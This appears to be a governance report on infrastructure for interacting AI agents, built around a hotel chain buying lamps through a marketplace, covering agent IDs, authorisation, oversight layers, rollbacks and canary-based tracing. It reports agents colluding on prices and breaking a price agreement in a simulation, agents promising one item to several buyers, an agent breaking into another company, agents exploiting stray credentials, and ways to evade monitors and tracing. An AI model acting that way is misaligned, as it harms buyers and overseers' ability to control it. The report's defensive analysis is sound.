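# Infrastructure for governing interacting AI systems: whether it can be built and what reference implementations show

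## What are interacting AI agents, and what does governing them involve?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that works through a task by repeatedly planning a step, acting through software tools and observing the result. Unlike a chatbot that only answers its user, an agent can also place an order, write to a stranger or change a file. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. As more principals use agents, the agents increasingly deal with one another, and these interactions can cause harm even when no single agent is defective. Governing interacting agents means settling who may act for whom, keeping track of what the agents do, and being able to stop harmful actions or correct their effects, often when no one party controls every agent involved.

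*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, identifies an agent by its loop. In this loop, a language model plans, and the software around it turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system once one of them can affect what another does or knows, for example through a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both agents read and write. Like the study, this report uses verbs such as "negotiate" and "collude" to describe what agents do and with what effect, without implying anything about human-like intent.

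### Three agents and four firms

Suppose a hotel chain needs 2,000 desk lamps before it opens a new building. Its purchasing agent goes to an online marketplace, where two lighting suppliers each run a sales agent that quotes prices and closes deals. Each of the three agents belongs to a different firm. A fourth firm runs the marketplace. It sets the terms of participation, carries the messages and records the sales.

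Part of this arrangement already exists. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within limits that Walmart sets, although Reid and colleagues note that humans still negotiate for the suppliers. The firms they consulted in mid-2026 mostly kept their agents to internal work or narrow customer-facing tasks, and rarely connected agents to each other deliberately. The lamp market therefore goes slightly beyond current practice.

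Things can go wrong in this market in at least three ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whether the agents share an objective and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same or nearly the same goals. Once the hotel chain and a supplier have agreed on a price, both want the delivery to succeed. But the buyer's agent fills in the order form's "deadline" field with the date by which the lamps must arrive, and the supplier's agent treats it as the date by which they must leave the warehouse. The lamps arrive late, and the hotel opens without them.

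Hammond and colleagues produced a failure of this type in a driving simulation. They trained one model to give way to emergency vehicles by moving right, following US convention, and another to move left, following Indian convention. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The trained models failed because each followed the rule it had learned and the two rules were incompatible, not because either drove poorly. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the researchers expect such problems to ease as agents get better at communicating.

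Conflict arises among agents whose objectives differ but leave room for mutual gain. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. Their example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The purchasing agent could do the same with lamps, reserving the full 2,000 from each supplier while it waits for a better price. If the suppliers respond by demanding large deposits from everyone, the buyer has to pay them and the suppliers lose sales, and all three firms may end up worse off than under a modest limit on reservations.

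Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between competing sellers. Suppose each supplier tells its agent to maximise profit. Each agent observes that its rival matches every price cut and follows most price rises, so both stop cutting and the hotel chain pays more. The agents can do this without exchanging a message. Something similar seems to have happened among German petrol stations after 2017, when many adopted pricing algorithms much simpler than today's agents. Hammond and colleagues cite a 28% rise in margins where two stations competed. Reid and colleagues, drawing on work by the same economists, give roughly 36% for markets with two or three stations.

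Agents built on language models can also collude openly. In the testing company Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business, three recent models began coordinating prices by email once their machines were due to compete on the same street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. A marketplace operator could find the emails behind such an agreement, but would have only the prices as evidence of tacit collusion.

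### Why checking each agent alone can miss the problem

An inspector who examined the lamp suppliers' agents one at a time might approve both. Each agent stays within its permissions, raises its price as any seller may, and serves its principal faithfully. Faithful service is part of the difficulty because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

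An inspector who examines each negotiation separately can also miss faults. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents each, then put five models in turn in charge of 20 of those agents for another seven simulated days. Under ordinary instructions, with no pressure to cheat, all five models attempted to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Each negotiation could look reasonable by itself, so an inspector would have to compare them with the seller's inventory to find the fault.

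A careful test of one seller across all its deals could catch a double promise, but it could not settle whether two sellers were tacitly colluding, because the evidence for that lies in how their prices move together. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that single-agent test results generally cannot predict coordination failures, since an agent that meets its specification may still produce unsafe outcomes when coupled with others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks organisations to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when every agent has passed its own evaluation.

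Checking agents individually is still useful because many multi-agent failures begin as one agent's mistake, which other agents accept and pass on. More reliable agents make fewer mistakes that can spread.

### How much one firm can control

Reid and colleagues focus on four practices that become harder when agents interact. Attribution is working out which agents and principals caused an outcome. Authorisation is ensuring that an agent acts within a mandate from its principal. Oversight requires that people can see and understand what agents are doing in time to intervene. Evaluation establishes whether the system is fit for purpose, both before and after deployment.

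Who can carry out these practices depends on the governance tier, meaning how much common authority binds the interacting agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers, which the table applies to the purchase of the lamps.

| Governance tier | The purchase at this tier | What the hotel chain can do alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | The purchasing agent deals only with the chain's own budgeting and stock-keeping agents | Fix the message format, set every agent's permissions, test and log the whole system, reverse its actions | Little, apart from what the vendor of the underlying model controls |
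| Federated: several organisations accept common rules | The purchasing agent deals with the two suppliers' agents on the marketplace | Limit its own agent's tools and spending, filter incoming text, require human approval of large orders | Shared definitions, joint tests, records that join up across firms, cooling-off periods, monitoring of prices across sellers |
| Open: no common authority | The purchasing agent finds an unknown seller's agent on the internet | Treat the seller as untrusted, narrow what its own agent may do, or decline to deal | Trusted identities, reliable reputation records, a way to halt failures that spread across platforms |

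A company has less power to correct a mistake when its agent deals with parties outside its control. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure in its internal system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. If the other party were another of the company's own agents, the company could cancel the order. On a marketplace, the seller may already have acted on the deal, and the practical remedy is the operator's dispute process. With an unknown seller on the open internet, there may be no such process, and perhaps no way to find out who the seller is.

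Incentives also change. A firm has a strong incentive to correct errors among its own agents, but a supplier whose agent has drifted into collusion profits from it. Reid and colleagues therefore assign much of the work of countering collusion to the shared framework. In the lamp market, this means the operator, which can require every seller to monitor its agent and can watch prices across all sellers.

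A firm's tier depends on where it chooses to operate, not on how capable its agents are, but the firm can misjudge which tier it is in. If one of the lamp suppliers had built its sales agent to talk to human customers, it might regard the system as entirely its own. Once a customer sends an agent instead, the system includes an independently governed agent, and the supplier faces failures it never tested for.

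### What counts as agent infrastructure

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings, including other agents, people and institutions such as courts and markets. The definition excludes the memory systems and computing services that an agent needs merely to operate. Much work on AI safety instead tries to change the agent itself, for instance by training it to follow instructions. They compare that approach to driver training, and agent infrastructure to the traffic lights and roundabouts that change the conditions under which everyone drives.

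In their account, agent infrastructure has three functions. It can attribute actions and other information to particular agents or their principals, so that the hotel chain knows which company a quotation comes from. It can shape interactions, for example through a common format that gives "deadline" one meaning. And it can help detect and remedy harmful actions, as when the marketplace takes reports of a bad sale and reverses it. The components range from agent identifiers to tools for undoing agents' actions, and most need an institution to run them.

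The simulated market of Wang and colleagues illustrates the difference between the two approaches. Their platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so the sellers' agents had to avoid promising the same item twice. Developers could train those agents to keep better track of what they have promised. Alternatively, the platform could lock an item when the seller accepts an offer, which would block a second sale on the platform whichever model the seller used.

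### From a written specification to a deployed system

People who say that a piece of agent infrastructure "exists" may mean different things. They may mean only that it has a specification, a written statement of what a system must do. For example, there are mature written standards for decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, which would let an agent prove facts about itself without a central registry. However, Reid and colleagues observe that no widely trusted body issues such credentials to agents.

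A prototype is a working trial version of a system, built to learn from. For example, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents an open-source simulated market where researchers can run controlled experiments on trading agents.

A reference implementation is working software that follows a written specification and serves as a model against which developers can check other implementations. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it a "definitive interpretation" of a standard's requirements in its glossary entry *Reference Implementation*. It can show that the standard is implementable and help developers test whether different products work together, but it need not have the quality of a commercial product. CPython, for example, is the reference implementation of the Python programming language.

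The related check is a conformance test, which determines whether an implementation faithfully meets its specification, as NIST's *Conformance Resources and Information* explains. Passing the test doesn't show that the specification achieves its purpose. For example, both lamp suppliers could send price quotations that conform perfectly to the marketplace's format and still collude.

A pilot puts a system to limited use with real people and real stakes. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 company employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel runs, participants randomly assigned a weaker model got worse deals and did not seem to notice. Anthropic stresses that the participants were self-selected, and it did not make the market especially adversarial.

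A deployed system is one that people regularly use and depend on. An example is Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets certain cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, and the merchant and the banks involved can each recognise that an agent made the payment.

### Four questions about whether it can be built

Asking whether infrastructure for governing interacting agents can be built runs together four questions, and the evidence for each is different.

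- Can it be specified? Somebody has to state precisely what the system must do. That is fairly easy for the meaning of "deadline" and much harder for collusion, since two suppliers may charge the same price only because they face the same costs.
- Can it be made to run? A prototype or a reference implementation can answer this directly, at least for the conditions in which its builders run it.
- Does it work? Here the test is whether the system reduces the harm it is meant to reduce, with agents and principals like those it would meet in use. Running software does not establish that by itself.
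- Will it be adopted? Chan and colleagues note that an identifier for an agent is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for reversing an agent's mistakes can help even if few others adopt it. The answer may therefore differ from one component to the next, and for some of them it depends less on engineers than on whether marketplaces, competitors and governments agree to use the same system.

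## What technical components does the infrastructure need?

Chan and colleagues list nine components of agent infrastructure, and a single purchase can require all of them. Suppose the hotel chain's purchasing agent orders 2,000 desk lamps at $30 each from one of the two lighting suppliers on the marketplace. The lamps arrive with plugs that do not fit the hotel's sockets, and the chain wants its money back. Between the first message and the refund, the firms have to establish who is dealing with whom, what each agent may do, what the agents agreed and who must fix the problem.

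### Who is selling the lamps?

The hotel chain needs to know that the sales agent represents a real company. Identity binding establishes this by authenticating a legal identity, for example by checking the supplier's company registration, and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to licence plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry. The marketplace operator could keep the supplier's details private and release them only in a dispute, much as internet providers can share a customer's details in a criminal investigation.

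Binding gives the chain somebody to pursue if the deal goes wrong, and makes it harder for one seller to pose as fifty. It does not show that the seller is honest. It also reduces privacy somewhat, which matters little to a lighting company but more to a private person. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services could recognise the same agent, someone might piece these details together.

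Marketplaces and banks already check the companies and people who hold accounts with them. In 2025, Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for checks between agents. Groups now building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval include GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys, according to McConvey's *Agents are going rogue* (2026). FIDO's work on credentials that tie an agent to its user is still at an early stage, according to NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*.

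The chain may also want assurance about the agent itself, for example that a person reviews its quotations or that it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Certificates would provide this. An issuer checks a claim and signs a certificate for it. The purchasing agent then verifies the signature and confirms that the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with. If the claim stops being true, the issuer revokes the certificate.

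A valid signature proves who made a claim, but the claim's reliability depends on how well the issuer checked it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Some claims can't be verified by any issuer. For example, no current test can guarantee that a sales agent will never misdescribe a product. Standard certificate formats exist, but Reid and colleagues observed that no widely trusted body issues certificates to agents.

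An agent ID would bring this information together. At minimum, it is a unique identifier for one running agent, cryptographically protected against forgery, and it can link to the agent's certificates and its principal. The purchasing agent would check that the sales agent controls the ID, look up what the ID links to and store the ID with the order. If the sales agent creates a subagent to arrange freight, the subagent's ID can link back to the sales agent. Older identifiers cannot do this reliably, because a login token usually works for only one service and many users may share an internet address.

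Software companies are building agent ID systems for use inside firms, but by mid-2026 nobody had ratified a single standard, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*. The US government also has no unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies, according to the official Doug Cossa in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Copies, forks and mergers

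An ID is useful only if it is clear what it identifies. The same sales software may run as hundreds of separate agents, each with its own memory, tools and history of dealings, so Chan and colleagues attach the ID to the running agent. Existing standards are less exact about this. Flanagan reports that two working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, held a joint session where they discussed how loosely the field has distinguished software from a particular instance of it.

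The distinction matters because an operator can copy an agent, unlike an employee. Suppose orders surge while the sales agent is negotiating with the hotel chain, and the supplier duplicates the agent, including its memory. Both copies have a memory of offering lamps at $30. If the supplier also duplicated the agent's secret key, either copy can sign messages as the original, and the chain can no longer tell which one made a promise. The copies then diverge, as one learns that stock is short while the other keeps selling. When the rush ends, the supplier may merge the two records into one agent, which takes over both sets of promises and possibly two different sets of permissions.

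The identity system can handle copying fairly simply, by giving each copy a new key and a new ID that names the agent it came from. Merging two agents requires rules for which permissions and promises carry over. The cautious rule for permissions is to keep only those that both agents had. The merged agent should inherit all promises, because otherwise a supplier could escape an unwanted deal by merging the agent that made it into another. A supplier could also retire an agent with a bad record and start a new one, so complaints need to be recorded against the company as well as the running agent.

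### What may each agent do?

Once the marketplace can identify the purchasing agent, it has to know what the hotel chain allows the agent to do. The easiest way to give the agent access is for an employee to share their password with it, which NIST warns has quickly become common. The marketplace then cannot distinguish the agent from the employee, and the chain cannot prove afterwards which of them placed an order.

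OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, avoids this. The employee signs in to the marketplace and approves a limited set of permissions. The marketplace issues the agent a token, a piece of data that represents those permissions, and checks it whenever the agent makes a request. The agent never receives the password. A basic token works for anyone who holds it, including a thief, but an extension called DPoP requires the agent to prove that it also holds a matching secret key. Another extension allows finer permissions, so the employee could approve "lamps, up to $60,000" rather than a general permission to "make purchases".

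Workload identity is a way to verify which program is running. Under the SPIFFE standard, the computing platform checks what a program is and gives it a short-lived cryptographic credential, so nobody has to leave a permanent key in a file. The hotel chain's budgeting system can then confirm that a request came from the purchasing agent rather than another program on the network. WIMSE, a newer effort at the Internet Engineering Task Force, is meant to make such identities work across different systems. In the lamp purchase, workload identity would establish which program is calling, and OAuth would convey what the employee allowed it to do.

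These methods become less certain as agents delegate. The purchasing agent may ask a freight agent for a delivery price, and the freight agent may ask a warehouse agent about stock. Each should receive narrower permissions than the one before, since a freight agent doesn't need permission to spend $60,000 on lamps. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry the limits along the chain. The identity software company WorkOS notes that NIST treats delegation through several agents as an open question. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that the mechanics change again when delegation crosses organisations, as it would here.

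NIST has become a centre for this work. Its project began in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project adapts existing identity standards to agents instead of inventing a new framework (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*).

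The August post draws on those responses. Its central recommendation is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It criticises five practices: sharing passwords with agents, giving them long-lived keys, granting them broad access, running them under a person's local computer account, and relying too heavily on human approval. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The August post announced a follow-up on principles for durable agent identity, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October. The tenets appeared on NIST's cybersecurity blog, so they are non-binding guidance.

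NIST also plans a demonstration project with reference implementations, which would show whether products from different vendors can follow these practices together. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project does not aim to identify or manage outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. The project is therefore more relevant to how the hotel chain controls its own agents than to how it deals with an unknown seller.

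### Placing the order

The purchasing agent could use the marketplace's ordinary website, but the operator may prefer to give agents separate access, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. The channel could be a software interface designed for agents or a dedicated part of the network. If a malicious message began spreading from agent to agent, the operator could close the channel without affecting human customers. The operator could also require an ID from every agent that uses the channel.

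This protection covers only the agents that use the channel. An agent that can operate the website built for people has little reason to switch unless the channel is faster or more reliable, so the operator might allow more requests per minute on the channel. In 2025, Chan and colleagues thought that encouraging agents to use separate channels could be time-sensitive, because agents still struggled with websites built for people but might soon be able to use them.

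The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to build such an interface. It standardises how an agent connects to tools and data. The marketplace would offer functions such as "search the catalogue" and "place an order". The purchasing agent's software would request the list, and the model would choose a function. The software would then send a structured request, and the marketplace would return the result. The protocol also lets a tool's operator ask the user for more information midway through a task. NIST cautions that someone could abuse this feature to collect passwords, and the protocol includes a warning to developers not to use it for sensitive information.

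Google's Agent2Agent protocol covers back-and-forth exchanges between agents. A sales agent, for example, may make a counter-offer, whereas a catalogue search only returns an answer. The supplier publishes a description of what its sales agent can do and where to reach it. The purchasing agent sends the sales agent a task, such as a request for a quotation, and the two exchange messages until they finish or abandon the task. The messages travel over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages.

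Chan and colleagues treat protocols like this as one part of inter-agent communication, which also needs a way to address agents and rules for how they communicate. A shared message format does not ensure that both agents interpret a message the same way. The two agents could exchange valid Agent2Agent messages and still disagree about whether "standard plug" means the hotel's standard or the factory's. Either the marketplace would have to define such terms for lamp orders, or the agents would have to agree on them. Chan and colleagues describe a proposed protocol in which agents use ordinary language to agree on a more precise format, then use that format for the rest of the exchange.

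Before the purchasing agent commits $60,000, the hotel chain may want a person to look at the order. An oversight layer has a monitor that detects when an action needs attention and an interface through which someone can intervene. The monitor might hold any order above $50,000 and show a manager the price, the supplier and the specification. The manager can approve the order, reject it or supply missing information, such as the country where the hotel is. The layer also records the decision.

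Many agent frameworks include approval steps, and a firm can benefit from them even if no other firm has any. They guarantee that flagged actions wait for a decision, but not that the decision is careful. A manager who receives forty requests a day from a purchasing agent may start clicking "allow" by reflex, and the approval record is then little evidence of careful review. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send a victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. One partial solution is to have the manager approve a plan for the whole task in advance. Another is to let an automated monitor handle routine cases, although monitors that are cheaper to run will miss more.

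The supplier now has to trust that the hotel chain will pay, and the chain has to trust that the supplier will deliver. A commitment device enforces such promises. The simplest one here is escrow, in which the chain pays $60,000 to the marketplace, which releases the money to the supplier once the lamps arrive. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, could do the same automatically, and the supplier's agent could inspect its terms before accepting. Chan and colleagues see little need to redesign smart contracts for agents. But many agreements depend on facts in the physical world, which makes them difficult to enforce this way. For example, a contract that pays when the courier scans the delivery would pay even if the lamps had the wrong plugs.

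A commitment device can also enforce harmful agreements. The two suppliers could each put $100,000 into a contract that confiscates the deposit of either one that sells below $30. Tacit collusion is fragile because either seller can gain by cutting its price, and this contract would remove that incentive. A marketplace that offers agents general-purpose commitment tools therefore needs rules about what they may commit to.

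### What authentication and authorisation leave open

The plugs in this purchase are wrong even though every check may have succeeded. The sales agent had a genuine ID, the company behind it was real, the purchasing agent had permission to spend the money, and a manager approved the order.

Authentication established where the messages came from, and authorisation established that each firm allowed its agent to make deals of this sort. Neither showed whether the sales agent described the lamps accurately. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the identity systems now being built for agents to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. Flanagan adds that knowing which software made a request reveals little about whether to allow it, and that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

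Agents can behave badly without exceeding their permissions. Wang and colleagues observed agents promising one item to several buyers, and all of those agents were entitled to sell. Tight permissions also do not guarantee containment. NIST warns that an agent may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access than anyone intended.

Records of identity and authority help settle who is liable, but they are not enough on their own. Suppose the logs show that the sales agent offered "standard plugs", that the purchasing agent accepted without asking which standard, and that the manager approved a summary that did not mention plugs. Even with all three facts certain, a court could assign the loss in several ways. Chan and colleagues note that responsibility may fall on the employee who uses an agent, on a manager who reviews its actions and on the company that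 employs them both. Who is liable depends on contracts, law and the institutions that apply them.

### Getting the money back

In Chan and colleagues' account, incident reporting needs tools for people and agents to file reports, a way to filter out worthless reports, and a method of analysing and acting on the rest. When the hotel chain reports the faulty order, its purchasing agent could attach the sales agent's ID, the messages and the order. If four other hotels report the same mistake, the operator can see a pattern that no single buyer could. Such reports are especially useful when an agent runs on its owner's private computer, because no outside company monitors it and the parties it deals with may be the only witnesses.

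A dishonest rival could use the same tools against the operator by having its own agents file hundreds of plausible complaints against the supplier. Requiring a verified identity from each complainant would help, but it would disadvantage those who have good reason to stay anonymous. Companies may also hesitate to report their own agents' failures for fear of bad publicity. Aviation reduced this reluctance with confidential reporting, which helps an industry learn from mistakes but does less to hold anyone accountable.

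As of 2025, some AI companies paid people who found flaws in their systems, and several civil society groups collected reports of AI incidents. But Chan and colleagues found no mechanism that committed a government or an industry to respond, and none that accepted reports from AI agents.

A rollback voids or reverses an agent's action. It needs a mechanism for undoing the action and a way to request that it be undone. On the marketplace, the operator could cancel the sale, return the $60,000 from escrow and instruct the supplier to collect the lamps. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges. Researchers have built a system that can undo agents' actions on a computer by restoring a saved state.

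Reversing an order does not undo all its effects. The marketplace can refund the price, but the guests have still spent an evening in the dark, so compensation has to cover the remaining harm. Easy reversals also change behaviour. If the hotel chain knows it can undo any order, it has less reason to supervise its agent, and the supplier finds it harder to predict how many sales will stand. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms as one remedy. For example, a firm might have to pay a premium, or bear the first part of each loss, before it can use a rollback.

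### Tracing an agent that nobody registered

Both firms in this dispute had registered with the marketplace. Now suppose an unknown sales agent emails the hotel chain, collects a $12,000 deposit for lamps that do not exist, and keeps writing to other hotels. The agent has no ID, and the chain has only the emails.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace such an agent to the account behind it without requiring anyone to register agents in advance. They start from the fact that many capable agents run on a language model that another company, the vendor, hosts. The vendor records each call to the model along with the time, the session and the customer's account, but does not see what the agent does elsewhere. The victim sees what the agent does but not the account. The protocol connects the two:

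1. The hotel chain reports the agent to an authority whose requests the vendor accepts, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority secretly chooses a set of distinctive signals, called canaries, and places them where the agent will read them. It might reply to the agent's email and mention a reference code such as "RMA-7T4Q19".
3. The agent passes the reply to its model, and the text enters the vendor's log.
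4. The authority sends the vendor the canaries and the short period in which the agent read them.
5. The vendor searches that period for sessions that contain enough of the canaries, and finds the account. It can then warn the customer, suspend the account or preserve evidence for a legal request.

A fraudster could defeat the reference code with software that rewords each email before the model receives it. Against such operators, the protocol puts canaries in the meaning of the email. For example, the authority might pose as a buyer and write with an unusual combination of subject and tone. The agent needs that information to reply convincingly, so removing the signal also removes something the fraud depends on.

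Each of these signals is less distinctive than a code, so the authority needs several. Suppose each signal would appear by chance in 1 of every 100 sessions, and the vendor handled 100,000 sessions in the relevant period. One signal would match about 1,000 innocent sessions. Three independent signals would together match 1 session in a million by chance, or an average of 0.1 innocent sessions. The narrow time window also reduces false matches because it leaves fewer sessions to search.

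Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on agents that handled communications, browsed the web and carried out cyber operations. Exact codes gave near-perfect detection when the operator did not try to evade them. Canaries based on meaning remained effective when operators filtered or rewrote incoming text. The log search was practical at the scale of a large vendor.

These results apply under fairly strong conditions. The vendor must keep logs and search them honestly, and the authority must be able to get the agent to read text it supplies. The protocol therefore can't trace a fraudster's agent that has taken the deposit and stopped reading its email. It also doesn't cover operators who run a model on their own machines. Even when a trace succeeds, it identifies only an account, and investigators may still have to find the person who opened it.

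Even so, it addresses a gap exposed in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. Chocron and colleagues recount that the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

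### How mature is each component?

The table ranks the components from most to least ready for dealings between different firms' agents. It includes tracing, which is not on Chan and colleagues' list. Its entries for commitment devices, incident reporting and rollbacks reflect their 2025 account.

| Component | What exists | What is missing between firms | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight layers | Approval steps in many agent frameworks | Little, since a firm can use them alone; human attention is the weak point | Deployed |
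| Agent channels | Software interfaces for agents, many using the Model Context Protocol | A reason for every agent to use them | Deployed in part |
| Inter-agent communication | Agent2Agent and similar protocols | Shared definitions of business terms; wide use across firms | Deployed in part |
| Identity binding | Checks on companies and account holders | A common way to link them to agents | Deployed for people and firms, early for agents |
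| Rollbacks | Refunds and card disputes; a research system for undoing agents' actions | Reversal outside payments and single platforms | Deployed for payments, prototype for agents |
| Commitment devices | Escrow, legal contracts, smart contracts | Reliable data about physical events; limits on harmful commitments | Deployed for people and firms, little that is specific to agents |
| Agent IDs | Identity standards and products for use inside firms | A ratified standard that other firms recognise | Specifications in progress |
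| Tracing | A tested research protocol | Vendors and authorities that have agreed to use it | Prototype |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary databases and rewards for finding flaws | Reports from agents; anyone with a duty to respond | Early, and for human reports only |
| Certification | Formats for signed claims | Trusted issuers; tests that could support many of the claims | Specification only |

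The components that detect or remedy harm vary in maturity. Incident reporting and tracing rank near the bottom of the table. Rollbacks rank higher because payment systems have reversed transactions for decades, and an agent's payment can use the same process. Oversight layers, which detect harmful actions before they happen, are already in wide use. Certification ranks last, although it is meant to help firms avoid bad dealings in the first place rather than detect or remedy harm.

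The claim is more accurate for harm that crosses organisational boundaries. A hotel chain can stop its own agent, and a marketplace can refund a sale it processed, but neither can force an unknown seller's model vendor to search its logs. Commercial incentives may keep this gap open. Firms will pay for protocols that help them close deals, but reporting a failure can damage a firm, and reversing a sale costs the merchant money. Chan and colleagues therefore expect that accountability for incidents will probably require some government intervention.

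## What institutions have to operate and enforce it?

Suppose the marketplace refunds the hotel chain's $60,000 for the lamps with the wrong plugs. Software moves the money, but people at the marketplace admitted the supplier, kept a record of which company was responsible for the sales agent, read the messages and decided who was at fault. They could also have fined the supplier, suspended its agent or changed the rules so that every listing must include the plug type. Somebody has to hold these powers wherever agents from different firms deal with one another.

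Software alone cannot supply that authority. If the marketplace revokes the sales agent's ID, the agent keeps running, and it loses business only if buyers check the ID and refuse to deal with it. Someone also has to decide which meaning of "standard plug" binds the two firms. The marketplace operator has the right to decide under its contracts with members, but nobody has that right over an unknown seller on the open internet.

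### Five jobs and who could do them

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo that grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, calls for five actions: identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise. A follow-up seminar, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), considered who should carry out each one. All five have plausible candidates, but each candidate lacks something it would need to do the job.

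Identifying agents requires standard agent IDs and registries that keep current records of agents and who is responsible for them. A marketplace can run a registry for its own site but cannot make other sites honour it. A private registry could cover many sites, but Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that private schemes can only manage relations among their members and the parties to a deal, which leaves out bystanders harmed by an agent. Governments can bind everyone in their territory, but few have used that power for AI. Hadfield finds no AI-specific registration regime in the United States, while China registers algorithms and chatbots.

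National digital identity schemes are another candidate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of them yet verifies AI agents, although Estonia is testing ID codes for agents. Some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorised.

In the memo, evaluation means testing how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude or give way to hostile influence. An AI company can test its own models but not its rivals' agents. Independent evaluators have the expertise but generally depend on AI companies for access. European authorities can demand documents and, under certain conditions, source code, but they are short of specialists. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025 for all its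 work, from compliance to promoting AI for social good. METR, a private evaluator that focuses almost entirely on risks from agents, had 30. Senior technical staff earn $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR.

Monitoring has to be continuous, and the memo calls for automatic containment that can keep up with AI systems. A circuit breaker, for example, automatically suspends activity when a measured risk passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues suggest that a firm limit how fast its agent acts, how many resources it uses and how often it calls its tools, but warn that the right thresholds are hard to set. A marketplace can impose similar limits on its members. Beyond a single platform, nobody has a general right to collect and combine different firms' logs. The format of those logs is a smaller obstacle because OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring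 software, has published conventions for tracing an agent's actions, tool calls and decision points (Srinivasan, 2026).

Reporting should reveal incidents before they spread. In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. The incident practices that US agencies issued in October 2026 are voluntary, so a firm that doesn't want to disclose a failure can ignore them. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish "deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, with figures such as the number of attempts by agents to escape or collude. They expect that if one company does this, others could face pressure to follow.

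The memo points to liability, insurance and procurement standards as incentives. Courts can order compensation only from a defendant they can find. Insurers can price a risk only if they know who would bear the loss, and a government buyer can set terms only for its own suppliers. Participants in the workshop behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* therefore favoured assigning responsibility in advance, for example through strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it was careful. Each company would then know which risks to guard against. Blycha and colleagues caution that strict liability could deter firms from using agents unless they can manage and insure the exposure.

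In the lamp dispute, the marketplace judged who was right and changed the rules, two powers that the five actions don't list separately. Three recent proposals for legal infrastructure assign these powers quite differently.

### A public register and a duty to check it

Hadfield proposes requiring every AI agent that acts with a high degree of autonomy in markets to have a public, durable and traceable identity. The idea comes from company law, where someone who sues a corporation does not have to track down its shareholders because a public register gives the name and address of a representative who accepts legal papers.

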